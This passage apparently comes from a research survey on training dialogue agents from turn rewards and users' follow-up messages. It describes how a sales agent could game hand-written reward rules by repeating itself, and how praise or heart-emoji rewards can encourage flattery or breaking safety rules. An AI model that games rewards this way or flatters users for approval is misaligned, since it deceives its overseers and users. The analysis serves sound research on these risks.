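| Full method | 24.44% | 66.72 |
| Full method without separate scaling | 24.13% | 64.09 |
| Full method on single turns only | 21.64% | 60.09 |

Training on whole conversations mattered much more than separate scaling, which added only 0.31 points to the conversion rate. The agent also repeated itself across turns slightly less without separate scaling (in 1.7% of cases, compared with 2.7% with it). If the session reward had been outweighing the rule against repetition, we would expect more repetition without separate scaling.

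The turn rewards came from hand-written rules, which a policy can exploit. They favoured replies of about 30 tokens and penalised repeating earlier text or copying the company's sales script, but the formula printed in the paper applies the penalty only when a reply does both. An agent could therefore repeat its own earlier messages and still earn the full reward, as long as those messages differed enough from the script. Yang and colleagues think overfitting to such rules explains why compliance suddenly collapsed in one of the methods they compared.

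They also report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 combinations of products and customer types. This suggests that the simulator distinguishes easy sales from hard ones, but the correlation doesn't show that a policy which improves by two points in simulation will also sell more to real customers.

### Users' next messages as feedback

Real conversations may contain some turn-level feedback, because people often react to a response in their next message. When the grinder customer repeats that she only wants a lid, she is correcting turn 2.

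Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, even for WildChat alone. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17% contained negative feedback and about 82% were neutral. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% as new attempts that contained feedback, or about 36% excluding opening messages, and only 1.25% as praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) manually reviewed 109 conversations from WildChat and another collection, and found feedback in more than half of the messages at later turns.

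These studies used different samples and definitions. Jin and colleagues, for example, also counted messages that only refined a request. Automatic counts can also be unreliable. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues marked.

Jin and colleagues turn such messages into training pairs. An ordinary transcript has only one response at each turn, so a model reads that response and the user's complaint and writes a better version. DPO then treats the new version as the winner and the original as the loser. In the grinder conversation, the complaint in $s_3$ would lead to a new turn 2 that offers a lid.

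The method improved instruction-following and adaptation to individual users, but only with careful filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, so they still depended on a preference model trained elsewhere. They also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment, simulated users pointed out errors that human annotators had already found.

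Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's rewrites of responses that users had complained about. Using the content of the complaints helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench. They also compared the rewrites with responses that the stronger model wrote from scratch, without the complaint. A reward model given only the original request scored the responses from scratch higher 81% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the split was almost even. One explanation is that complaints often add wishes that weren't in the request, and a policy doesn't have this information when it writes its first answer.

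Users' reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. *WildReward* found that people criticise a model when it correctly refuses a sensitive request. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules. Training on praise could therefore make a model more willing to do harm.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on heart emojis, which users can attach to responses with a single click. Hearts are rare, but the paper uses them because they are easy to interpret and correlate with longer-term satisfaction. A heart shows that someone liked a response but not whether it was correct, so a policy might earn more hearts through flattery.

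It is harder to get customers to buy something through flattery alone. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines purchases with the instructions customers give during a conversation, which it converts into feedback on individual tokens. It reports better recommendations and more helpful responses than strong baselines, without human annotation. The tests used logs from an online shop, so they don't show whether customers who talked to the new agent would buy more or be happier with what they bought.
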